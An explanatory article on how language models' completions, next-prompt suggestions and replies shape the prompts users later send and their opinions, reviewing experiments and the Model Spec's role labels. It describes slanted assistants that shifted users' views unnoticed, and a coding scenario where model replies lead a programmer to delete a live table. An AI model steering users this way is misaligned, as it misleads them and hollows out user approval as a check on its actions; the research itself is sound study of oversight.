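# How language models shape the prompts their users later type

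## What counts as a user's own prompt

Most people use a language model through a chat, where each message they send is a prompt, whether they typed it, pasted it or accepted it from a suggestion. From the second prompt onward, the user can see the model's earlier replies while writing, and many products also draft some of the user's messages. A completion is text that a model proposes to continue what someone is writing. A next-prompt suggestion is a whole message that a model proposes the user send next, shown in grey text or on a button. An offer is a next step that the model proposes inside its reply, such as "Shall I also update the tests?"

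Researchers have tested experimentally how text of this kind changes what people write next and, in some cases, what they believe. The results matter for AI safety because developers treat users' instructions and approvals as a check on what a model does, and an approval is a weaker check if the model helped to produce it. How much weaker depends on how much of the user's input came from the model. That share is hard to measure and even to define, because "the user's own prompt" can mean several things.

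### The label "user"

Chat software marks some messages as the user's. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label that specifies its source. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" those from whoever built the application, "assistant" the model's own text, and "tool" the output of programs such as a web browser. "User" marks input from end users, but it is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

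The "user" label records the channel through which a message reached the model, not who wrote the words. The application sets the label, not the model. If a user pastes in a paragraph from a colleague's email, or from the model's last reply, the whole message goes in under "user". OpenAI blurs this a little in its reference pages for programmers, describing user messages as "sent by an end user" on one page and defining the label as "the role of the author of a message" on another. People often send text they did not write, and they can even send text they have never seen. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that pasted text can contain characters that a terminal does not display. Claude Code removes these before it sends a prompt. In all these cases the labels are working as designed, and messages that carry the wrong label are a separate fault.

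The label on a message matters because it helps determine whether a model should follow an instruction. Under the Model Spec, an instruction in plain text in a user message binds the model unless it conflicts with something from the developer or from OpenAI. Assistant messages have no authority, and neither does quoted text inside a user's message, unless an instruction with authority tells the model to act on it. "Run the tests" therefore has no authority in the model's reply, but becomes an instruction when the same words appear in a user message. Among instructions of equal rank, a later message supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts, so a suggestion that the user accepted a second ago outranks a conflicting instruction that they wrote themselves an hour before.

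OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec on October 29, 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

### Words and ideas

Words are user-originated if the user first produced them and did not take them from anything the model showed. They are model-originated if the model first produced them, even if the user later typed or approved them. The same definitions apply to ideas.

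A prompt's words and its idea are worth judging separately because one can come from the user and the other from the model. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix and then a short write-up of it. After the fix, the model suggests the prompt "Now write it up", and the user accepts it. The words came from the model, but the idea came from the user's request two messages earlier. The reverse happens when a user reads a recommendation in a model's reply and asks for the same thing in their own words.

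"First" here means first between this user and this model, since neither of them invented a word like "cache". Both definitions depend on where a thought came from, which may not be clear from the text on the screen. A programmer who has worried about a problem for years and one who learned of it from the model thirty seconds ago can type identical sentences, but only the second programmer's idea is model-originated. The programmers themselves may not reliably remember where their ideas came from, since remembering the source of a piece of information, called source memory, is distinct from remembering the information.

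### Six prompts from one coding session

Suppose a programmer is working on a website with a coding agent, a model that can read and edit files and run commands. The programmer sends it six prompts over an afternoon.

1. "The login page is slow. Find out why." The programmer types this unaided, before the model has written anything.
2. "Yes, add the cache." The model has traced the delay to a database lookup that repeats on every page load. Its reply ended with an offer to add a cache, a store of recent results that makes most of those lookups unnecessary.
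3. "Run the tests." With the cache in place, these words appear in grey in the empty prompt box. The programmer accepts them with one key and sends them with another.
4. "Do this", followed by a five-step plan for moving the rest of the site to the cache. The model wrote the plan. The programmer copied it out of the reply and pasted it back.
5. "Clear stale sessions too." The programmer types every letter. But the model's last reply had mentioned "stale sessions", meaning records of logins that have expired and that nobody has removed, and the programmer had not thought about them before.
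6. "Delete the old session table." The programmer types this as well. No reply has named the table or proposed removing it. Several replies did describe logins as though the cache now handled all of them, and the programmer concluded that nothing used the table in the database any more.

All six go into the conversation under the label "user". By origin they look like this:

| Prompt | Words | Idea | Copied text |
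|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The login page is slow. Find out why." | User | User | None |
| 2. "Yes, add the cache." | User, apart from the phrase about the cache | Model | A short phrase from the offer just above |
| 3. "Run the tests." | Model | Model, unless the user already meant to | The whole message |
| 4. "Do this", plus the plan | Model, apart from "do this" | Model | Nearly the whole message |
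| 5. "Clear stale sessions too." | User, apart from "stale sessions" | Model | One two-word term |
| 6. "Delete the old session table." | User | Deleting: user. The table being unused: model | None |

Starting with "Run the tests", each prompt contains less copied text than the one before. The accepted suggestion matches the model's text completely, provided the application has logged it. The pasted plan matches an earlier reply except for two words, which are important because they give the plan the programmer's authority. "Clear stale sessions too" shares one term with a reply, and a programmer with a different vocabulary might have written "expired logins" and shared nothing. A search for copied text in "Delete the old session table" would find nothing.

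The model's part in the decision does not follow the same trend. Most programmers run the tests after a change, so the model may have contributed only the three words "Run the tests" and not the decision to run them. With the session table, the model's replies may have supplied the whole reason for acting. If the cache holds only copies and the table still holds the originals, dropping the table destroys live data because of a belief the programmer got from the model, and the replies could have led to that belief even if every sentence in them was true. But the programmer may have planned for months to drop the table, in which case the replies made no difference and the prompt would read exactly the same.

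The definitions also fit this last prompt poorly. The programmer was the first to suggest deleting the table, so the prompt is user-originated under the definition, but its premise is model-originated. Anyone who traces the origin of the instruction but not of the beliefs behind it will classify the prompt as the programmer's own.

Copied words are one trace of a model's influence on a prompt, but a rather poor one for approvals such as "Yes, add the cache". If the programmer had typed only "Yes", the message would have shared no words with the model's offer, but readers could still see from the preceding reply where the idea came from.

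### Next-prompt suggestions in Claude Code

Programmers have long used the Tab key to complete half-typed words in their editors. *The Era of Tab Continuation* (Pike, 2025) describes how the key's use expanded. In the code editor Cursor, pressing Tab accepts a prediction of the programmer's next change, based on recent edits, clipboard contents, outstanding error warnings and similar information. Claude Code extends this kind of prediction from the code to the conversation about it.

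According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code opens a new session with a greyed-out example command, which it picks using the project's recent file history. After the model replies, Claude Code can use the conversation so far to suggest the next prompt, such as the next step of a multi-part request or a natural continuation of the work. Tab or the right arrow key places the suggestion in the prompt box, and Enter sends it. If the user starts typing something else, the suggestion disappears, but the user may already have read it. The message they then send doesn't show this exposure, which means being shown model output, whether or not the user accepts it.

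The model that runs the session also writes the suggestions, through a short background request that costs little because it reuses the stored conversation. The same model therefore writes a reply and then drafts the user's response to it.

Claude Code does not show a suggestion after every turn. It skips them after an error, when the account is close to its usage limit, and in plan mode, where the model sets out a plan for the user's approval before editing anything. It also shows them less often when a user leaves many in a row unused, and displays a notice saying so and that using one will bring them back. How often a user sees suggestions therefore depends partly on how often they have accepted them before. The feature is off by default in some sessions, such as those that reach the model through a third-party provider, and an organisation can switch it off for all its staff.

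Another feature, "You should know", puts model-written text into prompts for nearly the opposite purpose. It is off by default. When it is on, a second agent running on the same model periodically rereads the conversation for something the user might have missed, such as a trade-off the main agent made without pointing it out. It then shows the user a short note, and one of the user's options is to have Claude Code quote the note into the prompt box, add a question and send it. The main agent sees the note only if it is sent this way. The resulting prompt is largely model-written, but it may still improve oversight, which is people's ability to see, judge and stop what an AI system does. A high share of model-written text in a prompt therefore does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

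People can disagree about how much an accepted suggestion shows about the user. Pike holds that much of knowledge work is follow-through, the steps that any savvy observer would expect next. If that is right, a good suggestion mostly saves typing, because the idea was effectively the user's already. This is convincing for "Run the tests" but less so late in a long session, because what an observer would expect next depends on the conversation so far, much of which the model wrote.

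### Prompts as evidence of what the user wants

The origin of a prompt matters more now that developers want models to do more than carry out instructions one at a time. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to act in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new edition has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A prompt is therefore both a request and evidence of what the user wants more generally, including later on, when the user may not be watching.

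For that second job, it matters where the prompt came from. An accepted suggestion is still evidence, since the programmer could have typed something else, but it shows only that the suggestion was good enough to send. If the programmer types "The login page is slow. Find out why" without a suggestion, the prompt shows what they chose from everything they could have asked for.

The new Spec already contains a similar warning. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI instructs the model not to treat its own forecast of what a user may decide as a decision the user has made. A next-prompt suggestion is such a forecast. Once the programmer presses Tab and Enter, the suggestion is labeled "user" in the conversation, and unless the application has kept a record, a model rereading the session cannot distinguish it from a decision the programmer reached alone.

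## How completions change what people write and believe

A completion can affect a text's wording, the position it takes, and the writer's own opinion afterwards. These effects can occur separately. Someone may borrow a model's phrasing to make their own argument, or accept a slanted sentence to save time without believing it. A change of opinion is the most awkward effect for anyone who relies on users' approvals. A user whose opinion has changed will write sincere prompts in their own words, like the one about the old session table, and those prompts may contain nothing copied from the model.

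Most of the experiments used captions or short essays, not prompts, which limits what they can show about a coding session.

### Wording

In 2018, Kenneth Arnold and others found that people wrote more positive restaurant reviews when their keyboard suggested positive phrases. Everyone in that experiment saw suggestions, so it could not show how writing with predictive text differs from writing without it. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos made that comparison in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), in which 109 people each wrote captions for twelve photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. For four captions the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it never did, and for the other four it showed them only when the model was confident. The model was trained on other captions and had no access to the photographs, so its suggestions reflected only the usual wording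 of captions.

Arnold and colleagues counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including the ones people wrote with suggestions off. Without suggestions, the average caption had 14.6 words, 6.7 of them unpredictable. With constant suggestions, it had 13.9 words, 5.6 of them unpredictable. The number of predictable words barely changed. So people left out about one unpredictable word per caption, such as "hitter" where the keyboard offered "man".

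Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because people wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter. Arnold and colleagues suspect that a suggestion sometimes makes a writer skip ahead. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it and leave out "green". That omission matters little in a caption, but in a prompt, a word like "expired" or "unused" may be all that limits an instruction to delete something, though people may be more careful with such words when more depends on them.

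Language models suggest longer stretches of text, which can affect style as well as single words. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 of the 118 got completions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without help. The researchers did not tell the model to favour either culture, but the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

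The completions made Indian and American essays more alike. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the average for an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without completions to 0.54 with them, and the Indian writers' essays changed more. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the writer's country, which was right for 90.6% of essays written without completions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails alone, which mention no dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above chance. Better grammar does not explain the change, since the completions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' errors. One Indian participant who wrote without completions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one who had them wrote about family gatherings, new clothes and gifts.

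The tiny p-value overstates the evidence for the similarity result because the significance test treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent. The essays all come from 118 people, and each one appears in dozens of pairs. The drop in the classifier's accuracy supports the same conclusion and is less affected by this problem.

The completions may also have changed content. No Indian participant who wrote alone chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 who had completions did. Agarwal and colleagues consider these numbers too small for a firm conclusion. They also did not ask whether those three people really preferred sushi, so the completions may have changed what they wrote without changing what they liked.

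### The position a text takes

A much larger experiment measured both what people wrote and what they believed. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to argue that social media is good, and 491 wrote with one set to argue that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant spelled out a continuation in grey, letter by letter, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

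The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. To make it argue one side, the researchers put a hidden instruction in front of each participant's text. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, its suggestions still followed the writer's view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had begun.

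A separate group of 500 people then labelled each sentence of the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that it is bad and 28% that it is good. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the cause must be the content of the completions, not merely the presence of an assistant.

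Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and some pressed Tab to finish sooner, but that doesn't fully explain the assistant's effect. The model wrote more than three quarters of the text in about one in ten posts. On average, though, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model. The assistant also affected people who took their time. On a scale from −1 (all bad) to 1 (all good), it moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who spent four to six minutes by 0.20. This does not quite prove that slowing down helps, because people chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have had more to say.

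### The writer's own opinion

After writing, participants answered a survey about social media. In the control group, 35% said it is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved answers about as far the other way. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread), while the posts had shifted by half of one. Opinions may have moved less than the writing because some people accepted sentences they did not believe. But a single survey question is a cruder measure than a sentence-by-sentence reading, so the true gap may be smaller.

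Most participants did not notice the slant in the model's suggestions. Only 10% of those whose views matched the slant found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views opposed it. Between a fifth and a third of participants thought the model had changed or inspired their argument. They also don't seem to have been trying to please the researchers, since only 14% guessed that the study might be about the model's effect on opinions.

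Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then stick to what they had said. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but the results cannot show which individuals changed their minds. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had thought beforehand. These recollections differed somewhat depending on the assistant, which suggests that a few people had lost track of their earlier view.

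Several members of the team took up this weakness in a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, and some received completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without completions. All of them then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its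 purpose.

People who wrote with completions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side than those who wrote unaided. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average shift of half a point is substantial for one short essay, equivalent to half of the writers moving one step and the other half not moving.

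Roughly 30% of the people who saw completions accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well. This result is the most relevant to prompts, because a Claude Code user can also read a suggestion and type something else. However, people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group to begin with. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably leaned against the model's position at the start, and their measured shift, if anything, underestimates the effect of seeing the suggestions.

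The other experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Each person wrote about one of these topics, either with a slanted assistant running on GPT-4 or without an assistant. The researchers had asked for everyone's opinion weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed. People who saw the completions shifted in the direction of the slant, and the control group did not shift. Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it. Opinions on the death penalty are presumably firmer, but the completions still had an effect across the four topics.

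Again, few people noticed. About three quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither group shifted any less than people who were told nothing. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

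Warnings may work better when a model is openly arguing than when it is suggesting completions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Someone in a debate can discount what the other side says, but a writer who has been told that the completions are slanted may not be able to work out which thoughts are their own.

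### Whether writing is what persuades

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspected that what people write influences their own views. Earlier psychology research had found that getting people to write differently about an issue can change how they think about it. Several theories could explain this. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and come to believe it to relieve the discomfort. They may infer their opinion partly from what they wrote, as an outsider would. Or thinking of arguments for one side may make those arguments easier to recall when they take the survey.

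The fixed list of arguments helped separate the effect of completions from ordinary persuasion. If the arguments alone changed people's views, reading them in a list should have as much effect as seeing them while writing an essay. The list had less effect, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that the influence comes partly from people building the biased viewpoints into their own text.

The comparison shows that completions have an effect beyond that of the arguments in them, but it does not show that the extra effect comes from writing, because completions and lists differ in other ways too. People read the list before starting, and they could skim it. A completion appears while the writer is deciding what to say, and it continues the words they have just typed. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the model continued with the claim that the death penalty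 should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The completion presents the argument in the first person, as the writer's own, before the writer has made one. This timing or phrasing could persuade people who never accept a completion.

People who accepted no suggestions also changed their opinions, which shouldn't have happened if only accepted words could persuade. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that mere exposure may be enough, but that the team had not designed the experiments to pinpoint a mechanism. Someone could also read a suggestion, ignore it and then make the same point in their own words, in which case their writing might have persuaded them.

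In the earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence and by about the same amount throughout. If the assistant had persuaded participants by argument, the lean should have grown as they read more of its suggestions. The steady lean counts against gradual persuasion but fits several other explanations, including convenience.

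A more decisive experiment would show people the same completions at the same moments without letting them accept any, and then have some of them write about something else. Another would have people copy out the fixed list. If copying it changed opinions as much as the completions did, writing would be the likely cause. The answer matters for how products should present suggestions. If people are influenced by what they write, making them retype a suggestion in their own words could strengthen its influence, even though it sounds like a safeguard. If seeing the suggestion is enough, the only real protection is to withhold it until the user has decided what they want.

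### After the AI is gone

In all these experiments, the survey came soon after the writing. Two groups of psychologists have studied whether an AI's influence continues into judgments people later make without it. Both groups studied judgments about images, not the effects of language model completions. Most of these judgments had a correct answer, so the groups could measure errors directly.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease and had people diagnose it from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. These were right for most pictures but always wrong for those with a 40/60 split of the two colours, which people working alone seldom got wrong. In two of the experiments, the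 researchers introduced or removed the recommendations halfway through. The error rates on the 40/60 pictures were as follows:

| Group | Errors in first half | Errors in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI in first half only | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI at any point | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI in first half only | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: AI in second half only | 7% | 37% |

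Once the AI was gone, people kept making its particular mistake. In one experiment they made it at more than three times the normal rate, and in the other they did not improve significantly. They also made it on pictures they had not seen before. When the colours were evenly split, so that the rule gave no answer, people who had worked with the AI were more likely to choose the diagnosis it would have favoured. This happened even though about 80% of participants in Experiment 3 reported spotting mistakes in the AI's advice.

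Practice without AI did not seem to protect people. The participants in the last row of the table had done forty pictures by themselves, almost without error, but then repeated the AI's mistake as often as everyone else. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. The experiment does not quite test that habit, because its participants had practised the task but had not first committed to an answer on the picture in front of them.

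In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy before seeing an AI's answer to the same question. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. Before interacting with the AI, participants gave that answer 49.9% of the time. By the last of six rounds with it, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad". They had not yet seen the AI's answer for those faces, so they could not have been copying it and had instead picked up its general tendency. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such drift.

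In a similar task with moving dots, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. So people can become more accurate through the same process that passes on a model's errors, and a user who has learned from a good model is not necessarily a worse judge of it.

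In the faces and dots tasks, people were still interacting with the AI between judgments. Glickman and Sharot came closer to testing whether its influence carries over to later judgments made without it when they used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which portrayed financial managers as white men 85% of the time. After viewing these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The choices of a group that viewed abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

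Vicente and Matute describe an influence on behaviour "in the long term", but their participants did both halves of the task in one session. Glickman and Sharot say that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

### From slanted essays to everyday prompts

One objection to this evidence is that the researchers biased their assistants on purpose. The study of Indian and American writers largely answers this objection for wording, because nobody told its model to be Western. But the objection still applies to opinions, because every shift in opinion on a public issue described above came from an assistant that someone had set to take a side. GPT-3 also tended to go along with writers who argued strongly, and Jakesch and colleagues had to suppress this tendency. This suggests that an ordinary model would often reinforce a user's existing view, which could make people more certain but would not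 often change their minds.

A model can be one-sided without anyone intending it. Its first suggestion of a food or festival to Indian writers was always pizza, sushi or Christmas, none of which was a political choice. In a coding session, the slant is likely to come from the model's own work. A model that has just recommended a cache will probably suggest next steps that assume the cache was a good idea, and the programmer may have no prior opinion about caches for it to defer to. Completions plausibly move people most easily where their views are weak, though these experiments did not set out to test that. If so, completions may influence technical decisions that a user only half understands more than they influence opinions on the death penalty.

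Another objection is that prompts differ from essays in ways that would probably weaken the effect. People writing an essay on standardised testing state an opinion and defend it, and may persuade themselves as they do so, whereas a prompt like "Run the tests" contains no opinion to defend. A next-prompt suggestion is also usually much shorter than a 24-word argument, and users have more reason than paid essay writers to think about it, because the result affects them.

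Other differences could make suggestions more influential in prompts than in essays. The essay writers used their assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas a programmer may see suggestions all afternoon. People may also barely notice a completion while they are typing. Of the 12,015 completions that Agarwal and colleagues logged, people accepted 12.3%, and more than two thirds of the rejected ones vanished within half a second as the writer kept typing. Users are more likely to read a suggestion in an empty prompt box, because it appears when they have stopped and are wondering what to do next. We need experiments on prompts themselves, like the few on follow-up suggestions in chat, to learn which of these differences matters most.

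The essay experiments measured opinions only in the short term. The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from conversations in which an AI openly tried to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when 2,782 participants gave their opinions again five to ten months later. If the effect of completions fades at a similar rate, writing a single essay with them will have little influence on a person's opinions by the following year, although someone who writes with the same assistant every day doesn't have those months without it.

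A suggestion's influence fades slowly, but that does little to protect a programmer who is approving a particular action. The programmer responds within seconds of reading the suggestion, when its influence is strongest. If the prompt was an instruction to drop a table, the table will still be gone after the programmer's opinion has shifted back.

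## How a chatbot's replies shape the next prompt

A chatbot's reply can shape the next prompt by offering a next step for the user to accept, by affecting which question the user asks, or by supplying words that the user repeats. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled how the chatbot replied. The rest comes from logs of ordinary conversations, which record what people typed but not what they would have typed after a different reply.

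### Taking up offers

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people respond to offers. It uses about 825,000 turns, each a prompt and ChatGPT's reply, from 300 people who requested their chat histories from OpenAI and donated them. All were regular users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and they had written their prompts for their own purposes, not for a study.

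In 18.3% of turns, users followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed. In 24.6%, ChatGPT had proposed a direction but users did not follow it, and in the other 57.1% it had proposed none. Users therefore followed ChatGPT's proposals about 43% of the time.

Karnam and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the turns by comparing ChatGPT's message and the user's response with a statement that the user had either accepted the proposed follow-up or provided the information requested. A turn counted as followed if the exchange supported the statement, as declined if it contradicted the statement, and as containing no proposal if it did neither.

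Answering a question therefore counts as following. This makes sense in a study of who steers a conversation, because the model's questions affect what the user writes next, just as its offers do. But if the model asks which browser the login page is slow in and the programmer types "Firefox", the turn counts as followed even though both the word and the information came from the programmer. The 18.3% does not measure how often people accept offers, let alone how much of their prompts originated with the model.

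The steering labels are also imperfect. Human annotators checked 262 turns and found GPT-4o's labels 75% accurate. If the proportions above are roughly correct, a labeller that always answered "no proposal" would be right more than half the time. The split could easily be off by several percentage points, although a steady error rate would not produce a large change over time.

Karnam and colleagues did find a large change. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 11% of conversations contained at least one suggestion that the user followed. Afterwards the share rose to almost 50%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these are percentages of conversations or of turns, but conversations seems the likelier reading.)

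This could have happened without users becoming more compliant. ChatGPT made more proposals after the release, and the conversations in which it did so grew longer, so users had more chances to follow one. Someone who always accepts one offer in five will accept at least one in 20% of conversations that contain a single offer, but in 49% of conversations that contain three. More users also began to treat ChatGPT as a companion, and they followed suggestions in 42.3% of those conversations, compared with 25.3% of conversations in which they treated it as an adviser.

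The histories also can't show what people would have typed if ChatGPT had offered nothing. Someone who accepts an offer of a packing list may have been about to ask for one. If a model predicts well what its users want, they will accept many of its offers, even if the offers don't change what they do. To separate prediction from influence, researchers would have to withhold offers from some users at random.

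One experiment came close to this by varying how a chatbot's answers ended. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) analyses data from 282 of the 300 people recruited in Japan, who used a GPT-3.5 chatbot to help them form opinions on three debate topics. The researchers gave each person one of four chatbots at random. One simply answered questions. Another ended its first answer by mentioning someone who would favour the proposal and someone who would oppose it, without giving their reasons. If the topic was doggy bags, for example, it might mention that some restaurant owners would object.

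People asked 4.27 questions per topic when the chatbot hinted that some kinds of people disagree but left out their reasons, compared with 3.56 with a plain chatbot. When a third chatbot mentioned the same kinds of people and summarised their reasons in a line each, users asked 3.54. The extra questions therefore seem to have come from leaving out the reasons, rather than from mentioning disagreement.

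In this case, users may have benefited. After using the hinting chatbot, people wrote opinions that covered 47% of the arguments the researchers had listed for each topic, compared with 42% after using the plain one. They also spent almost two minutes longer on each topic with the hinting chatbot.

The last chatbot added links that people could click to ask about each person's reasons, so the links served as suggested next prompts. Its users clicked 3.55 links and typed 2.04 questions per topic, while the plain chatbot's users typed all 3.56 of their questions. The exact split is uncertain because 3.55 and 2.04 add up to more than the study's reported total of 4.96 questions. The links seem to have replaced some of the prompts that people would otherwise have typed. This group asked the most questions, but the range of arguments in their opinions was not significantly wider than in the plain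 chatbot group.

A commercial test suggests that the choice of suggestions also affects what users do outside the laboratory. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a 14-day trial in the image-generation part of the Qwen app, with millions of users in each group. The developers randomly assigned users to different methods of generating follow-up suggestions and showed everyone three suggestions at a time. The newer methods increased both the click rate on suggestions and the average number of turns per user, compared with a baseline method. Since every group saw suggestions, the trial cannot show how many turns people would have taken without any.

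People do not always send a suggested prompt unchanged. In *PromptHelper*, Kim, Teleki and Caverlee (2026) had 32 people each do four ten-minute writing tasks with a chatbot. In two of the tasks, participants could open a panel of suggested prompts based on the conversation so far. With the panel, they rated their ability to explore ideas higher, and their ratings of mental effort did not change significantly.

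Most of these participants said they had edited the suggestions or used them as inspiration. The design encouraged this by giving users bracketed alternatives to choose between. One participant copied the suggestions word for word to avoid confusing the AI. Another wrote, "I let the Prompt Helper design the road map for the conversation."

These results come from questionnaires rather than a comparison of the prompts, and the people in the essay experiments were poor judges of how much a model had influenced them. But if the questionnaire answers are accurate, a log of accepted suggestions would miss much of the influence, because it would leave out suggestions that people rewrote.

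### Choosing what to ask

A reply that offers nothing can still affect what the user asks about next, though it does not always do so, at least in workplace software. In *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024) classified questions that people asked an assistant in Adobe's marketing platform by how they related to the earlier conversation. They found that 36% were unrelated to it, 30% expanded on related topics, 11% followed up the assistant's response, and 23% fitted none of these categories. A related question need not result from the reply, though, since someone who starts out with a problem often has several questions about it.

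Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people ask questions that seek support for what they already think. In the first of two experiments, they asked 115 Americans to research one of three political questions, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot running on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, which the researchers had balanced between the two sides. Each person had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay.

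The researchers recorded each person's opinion beforehand and classified each of their queries as consistent with it, inconsistent with it or neutral. They subtracted the percentage of inconsistent queries from the percentage of consistent ones. A person who made three consistent queries and two inconsistent ones would score 60% minus 40%, or 20%. The average score was 1.5% for web search, 15.0% for the chatbot, and 16.2% for a version of the chatbot that cited its sources.

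People made about three and a half queries each, so a score of 15% means that the average person made roughly half a query more for their own side than against it. It does not mean that 15% of queries to the chatbot sought confirmation. Most queries were neutral.

The web searchers may have been no more open-minded than the chatbot users, because they could also choose which results to read. They opened an average of 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that did not. Chatbot users had no list of results to choose from, so a preference for agreeable information had to show up mainly in their questions. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people express more opinions when they write in a conversational style. Both explanations concern the chat format, not the content of the replies, and users typed at least one query in every session before the chatbot had replied.

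The other experiment tested the effect of content. Sharma and colleagues recruited another 148 people and gave each of them a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with the opinion they had stated. To create the slant, they removed the documents that argued for the other side and instructed the model to favour the chosen one. The average scores were as follows:

| Chatbot | Queries for own side minus queries against it |
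|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9% |
| Neutral | 15.6% |
| Disagreed with the user | 12.3% |

The researchers randomly assigned people to the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots but took the neutral group from the chatbot users in the earlier experiment, which makes comparisons with that group weaker. People using the agreeing chatbot made about one and a half more queries for their own side than against it, compared with about half a query more for people using the disagreeing one. Both chatbots had the same interface, so their replies must have caused the difference.

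The disagreeing chatbot hardly changed what people asked, compared with the neutral one. It did seem to affect their essays, in which the balance of sentences for their own side fell from 34.8% to 15.6%, although that difference was borderline statistically significant. People seem to have used some of the opposing arguments they were given without asking for more. It may be easier for a model to encourage a line of questioning that a user already favours than to start a new one.

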